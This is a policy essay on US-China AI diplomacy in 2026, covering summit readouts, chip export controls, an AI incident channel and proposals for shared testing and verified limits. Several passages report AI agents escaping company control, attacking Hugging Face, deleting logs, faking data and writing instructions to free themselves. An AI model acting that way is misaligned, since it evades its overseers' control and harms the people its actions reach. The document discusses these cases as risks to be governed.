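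Two former American officials disagree about what this meant. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese found the most extreme risks abstract because they were mainly interested in spreading AI through their economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were uninterested in human-level AI or unaware of its dangers. If Sullivan is right, stronger models and real accidents could change Beijing's mind, and Xi's later warnings about loss of control suggest this has begun. If Remler is right, the delegates may have understood the danger and preferred to bargain over chips.

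That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The promise was easy to make because neither government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested.

### Beijing, May 2026

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency line, which officials quietly discussed before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A senior American official told reporters that the line's form and formality were "yet to be determined". But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

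At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch talks between the two governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), they reached a broader understanding that the countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments have used the phrase in their accounts of later meetings, but it doesn't commit either of them to anything on AI.

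Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted it because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected more American controls whatever happened in the talks.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

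The AI dialogue met on Sunday 20 September in New York, as part of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one. A week before Xi's state visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic & International Studies had thought it "entirely unlikely" that the dialogue would meet in time. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end of a short report on trade.

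China's Commerce Ministry later confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helped because He and Bessent already met regularly and had the authority to make deals. But an economic negotiation is a poor place to settle how inspectors would examine a training run. Because the dialogue is tied to the trade relationship, a tariff dispute could also plausibly interrupt it, just as arms sales to Taiwan led Beijing to suspend nuclear talks.

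Xi and Trump met for about 90 minutes at the White House on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Xi said publicly that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

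China's official readout added that the two sides could discuss AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". It quoted Trump as saying that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump sounds noticeably more worried in the Chinese readout than in his own post that day, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he thinks.

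The two governments then published lists of what they had agreed. China's list, on which AI was the seventh of eight items, appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the American list. The lists match on the main points. The two countries established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither list includes a limit on AI, an inspection or a penalty.

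The two sides differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's list, published later, still used "AI". The American term is confusing because the administration uses it for AI of any kind, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about machines far more intelligent than humans.

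CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On 29 September, a Chinese government spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

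### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious plan in which the two sides would, besides setting up the incident channel, exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems but warned against illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

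Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Three accounts of what they decided about AI are hard to fit together:

- **China's account.** Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, citing Xinhua.
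- **Bessent's account.** He told the television channel CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI.
- **Trump's account.** He told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

Bessent's version is the most specific, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quoted him describing it in two ways. One covered "any military decisions", and the other said that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own targets in an operation approved by a general would satisfy the second but might not satisfy the first. Neither version would limit how capable AI could become.

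Trump's announcement went further than anything he had said in September. He said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Some minor websites have reported a signed accord on AI, but the official lists from September contain only the dialogue and the channel. The main claims about Shenzhen rest on what Bessent and Trump said afterwards.

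The two sides set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, again under the trade mechanism, according to the Taiwanese news site udn. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that they also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include commitments on AI, but nobody has said it will.

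The leaders' fourth meeting of the year is due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* says both confirmed in September that they would meet there, at Trump's Doral resort. It will be their next chance to agree in person on what "joint guardrails" means. Tariffs will probably take up some of their attention, because the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

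### Why each side suspects a trap

Sullivan says that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some reason to, since the United States leads in AI and restricts the chips China can buy. A request for restraint could be another way of keeping China behind. When Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", he was probably complaining about those restrictions.

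Beijing was likely to distrust the September appeals for a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. But Amodei's plan also includes controls on the chips that reach China. In his view the two belong together, because an American company can slow down more safely if Chinese competitors lack the chips to overtake it. A Chinese official could object that the plan lets the Americans choose how much to slow down while giving China no choice.

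Two days later the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo was answering the heads of private companies, whose appeal the American president also rejected. Washington had made no offer for Beijing to refuse, although people often cite the remark as a Chinese refusal to slow down. Guo's other remarks, in favour of "open and inclusive development", suggest little sympathy for slowing down. But He Lifeng was discussing AI with Bessent within a week, so the reply didn't signal that China would refuse to talk.

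Some Americans suspect a trap too. China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration both ended in agreements that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing pleading that it is behind and winning larger concessions. An AI agreement could repeat that pattern if negotiators gave China extra room to grow because its training runs are smaller, and Americans might then see the ceiling as help for a competitor.

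China could also argue that the danger comes mainly from the United States. American companies openly pursue human-level AI and have begun to use their best models to build the next ones, while Beijing says it is concentrating on applications. If only the Americans are approaching the point where people lose control, China could say it shouldn't have to give anything up to get them to stop. Remler would answer that China is behind because it lacks chips, not because it chose a safer course. American officials also have evidence that Chinese companies are trying to copy the strongest American models. China's argument is still awkward for Washington, because the clearest examples of agents escaping control came from American companies.

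### What Trump has rejected

Trump's most consistent position has been opposition to international regulation. He told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control.

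Trump's joint guardrails don't necessarily contradict those statements, because he mainly objects to rules made by many countries. An arrangement between two leaders would suit him. It might suit Xi less, because Beijing prefers agreements among many countries. But China has accepted a bilateral dialogue, so this disagreement need not prevent a deal.

His reluctance to slow down is a larger obstacle. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 20 November he had conceded that the technology might be "too super". WGCU noted that he was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He had also just lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties showed that they opposed unrestricted data centre growth. His opposition to guardrails can therefore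 change, but he announced the guardrails alongside a promise to keep building data centres, which would make little sense if he meant to stop frontier development.

He may also have been partly right that China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In the published accounts of the September and November meetings, Xi asked Trump for dialogue, cooperation and human control, but not for a ceiling on training, a ban on self-improving AI or even a slower pace. Xi might have asked for these in private, or might have thought it pointless because Trump had just rejected them all. Still, he missed a good opportunity to make Washington respond to such a request publicly.

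Senior officials below Trump doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. That objection matters less for what the two governments have discussed so far, because neither a channel for warnings nor a conversation about testing needs inspectors. Verification becomes essential when one side gives up something because the other has promised to do the same. The administration could therefore pursue every current proposal without addressing the objection.

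The cabinet also disagrees about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent takes a harder line. Bessent leads the AI dialogue and calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he believes this, he can agree to share warnings and tests, but would find it difficult to recommend a stop that gives up the lead.

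### Chip controls and what they could buy

American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips and the best chipmaking machines out of China. Washington has loosened and tightened the rules below that level several times:

- **January 2026.** The Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) recalls.
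- **Around the May summit.** Washington eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept strict control of the best chips and lithography equipment, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. China suspended its own export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.
- **16 November.** The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

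The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is now the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence to buy it. Few have been buying it. In September Stan reported that the licensed chips were not selling, and in November Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" because China wanted to build its own supply. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it no chips at all, though China would then make its own.

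Relaxing these controls is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for limits on AI. Chinese delegates raised the controls in Geneva, and Beijing complained about them again before the September summit. The two governments have also relaxed controls on chips and minerals, which shows they are willing to make concessions on technology they had treated as a matter of security.

However, the weak demand for H200s suggests that Beijing would want more than permission to buy them, perhaps better chips or chipmaking machines. Better chips would help China spread AI through its economy, and a ceiling on training would hardly interfere with that. In principle, each side could get what it says it wants. China would have computing power for its factories and hospitals, and the United States would have some assurance that nobody was using that power to train a stronger frontier model.

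But the same chips can do both jobs. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them could match Grok 4's training compute in two to five months, assuming the rates used earlier for hidden sites. Every chip Washington sold would therefore shorten China's breakout time. The exchange also favors China, which could abandon a limit overnight after receiving chips the United States can't recover.

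Washington could reduce that risk by selling chips in instalments, each to a registered data centre that inspectors could visit. If China blocked an inspection, Washington would withhold the next shipment. Sales on these terms would also improve the count of chips in China, which smuggling has made unreliable. Selling chipmaking machines would be a much worse concession unless inspectors could also work in the factories, because China could use the machines to make chips that the United States had not counted.

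Amodei would probably object that this trade gives up the advantage that makes an American slowdown safe. That objection is strong if the US sells chips for a vague promise, or before checks exist. It is weaker if both sides accept a verified ceiling, because export controls would then matter mainly as insurance in case the agreement failed. It might even be worth selling some chips to get the ceiling.

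Such a bargain may become harder to make over time. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, access to American chips will keep its value for a while. But every new restriction gives Beijing another reason to do without them, and access to them would be worth much less in a negotiation once China could make good substitutes.

Washington issued the latest restriction three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's ministries protested, but Xi still met Trump. At least for now, Beijing evidently treats chip controls as a grievance to raise in the talks rather than a reason to leave them.

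### Incident alerts, shared tests and limits

The proposals for cooperation differ in how much each side would have to give up.

| Proposal | What each side would do | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Warn the other about serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Shared testing methods | Compare ways of testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange | Supports discussing risks |
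| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Restrict the use of AI to build more capable AI | Has not proposed them; Trump opposes controls that would stifle AI | Has not proposed them; some Chinese scientists have |
| Verified stop | Halt development beyond set limits and accept checks | Has not proposed one; Trump rejects even a slowdown | Has not proposed one; the Foreign Ministry criticised appeals for a slowdown |

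Washington has publicly refused more than Beijing has. Trump has rejected a slowdown, a global mechanism and the sale of the best chips to China. Beijing has refused to discuss limits on its nuclear arsenal, and its delegates in Geneva would not take runaway AI seriously. But no American president is publicly known to have offered China a verified stop, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one.

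An incident channel is useful mainly for preventing a mistake from becoming a conflict. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether an American intelligence agency had sent them. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, and details of how the agents worked could help the bank remove them.

But OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it. The channel therefore depends on companies noticing an incident and reporting it to their own government. The receiving government would also have to believe the message. An intelligence agency caught hacking could claim that an AI had acted alone, and a true claim would be harder to prove if the agents had deleted their logs. The two sides could agree in advance to supply certain evidence with every alert, such as the model involved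 and its surviving records.

The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents hiding their tracks, faking data or writing instructions to free themselves from the company's control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials might soon ignore alerts if every case like these required one, but each government would miss the early signs if alerts were limited to attacks on the other country. A sensible first step would be for the governments to agree on which accidents to report, as Gong Ke suggested at the Hong Kong forum.

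Shared testing methods would come closer to what a stop requires. Over the summer, Washington adopted a loose framework for releasing frontier models, and China already has a similar process, according to the Los Angeles Times, so officials have two processes to compare. If both sides used the same test for whether a model could escape its operators' control or break into networks, they could later use that test to define a limit. Without agreed tests, the two governments would disagree about which models are dangerous.

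The exchange would have to leave some things out, because a detailed test of hacking ability is also a list of useful skills, and a developer could train a model to do well on it. Comparing methods would also not show either side what the other's models can do. Officials could share the test and report only whether a model had passed, but each side would then need some assurance that the other had run the test honestly. Even this limited exchange would therefore raise the question of verification, which American officials prefer to avoid.

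ControlAI's proposal for mutual limits on recursive self-improvement has a diplomatic advantage over a general stop. If Beijing really cares about applications and not human-level AI, it would lose little by agreeing. Washington could test this by offering such limits. A refusal would support Remler's suspicion that China wants the same capabilities as the Americans, though Beijing might also refuse because of the inspections.

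A limit on using AI to develop AI would hurt the United States badly and immediately, because Anthropic and OpenAI already use their strongest models to help train the next generation. Negotiators would have to decide how much AI help to allow. A ban only on work done without human involvement would leave most of today's work untouched, while a ban on all AI assistance would stop engineers from using AI to write ordinary code. The limit would also be harder to check than a ceiling on training.

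A verified stop has detailed drafts and public supporters, but no government backs it. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, with advice from ControlAI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, VOA reported. Congress could restrain American companies this way but not Chinese ones, so a president would still have to negotiate with Beijing for the same restraint there.

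Supporters of small steps hope these will make larger ones possible. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that an easier deal, on farm trade, could build trust before the two sides tackled AI and chips. In the same way, alerts might lead to shared tests and then to limits. But the two governments took almost three years to agree in principle on the emergency line that Xi seemed to want at Woodside. If full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away, as *AI breakout time* estimated, they would have to take the remaining steps much faster than the first.
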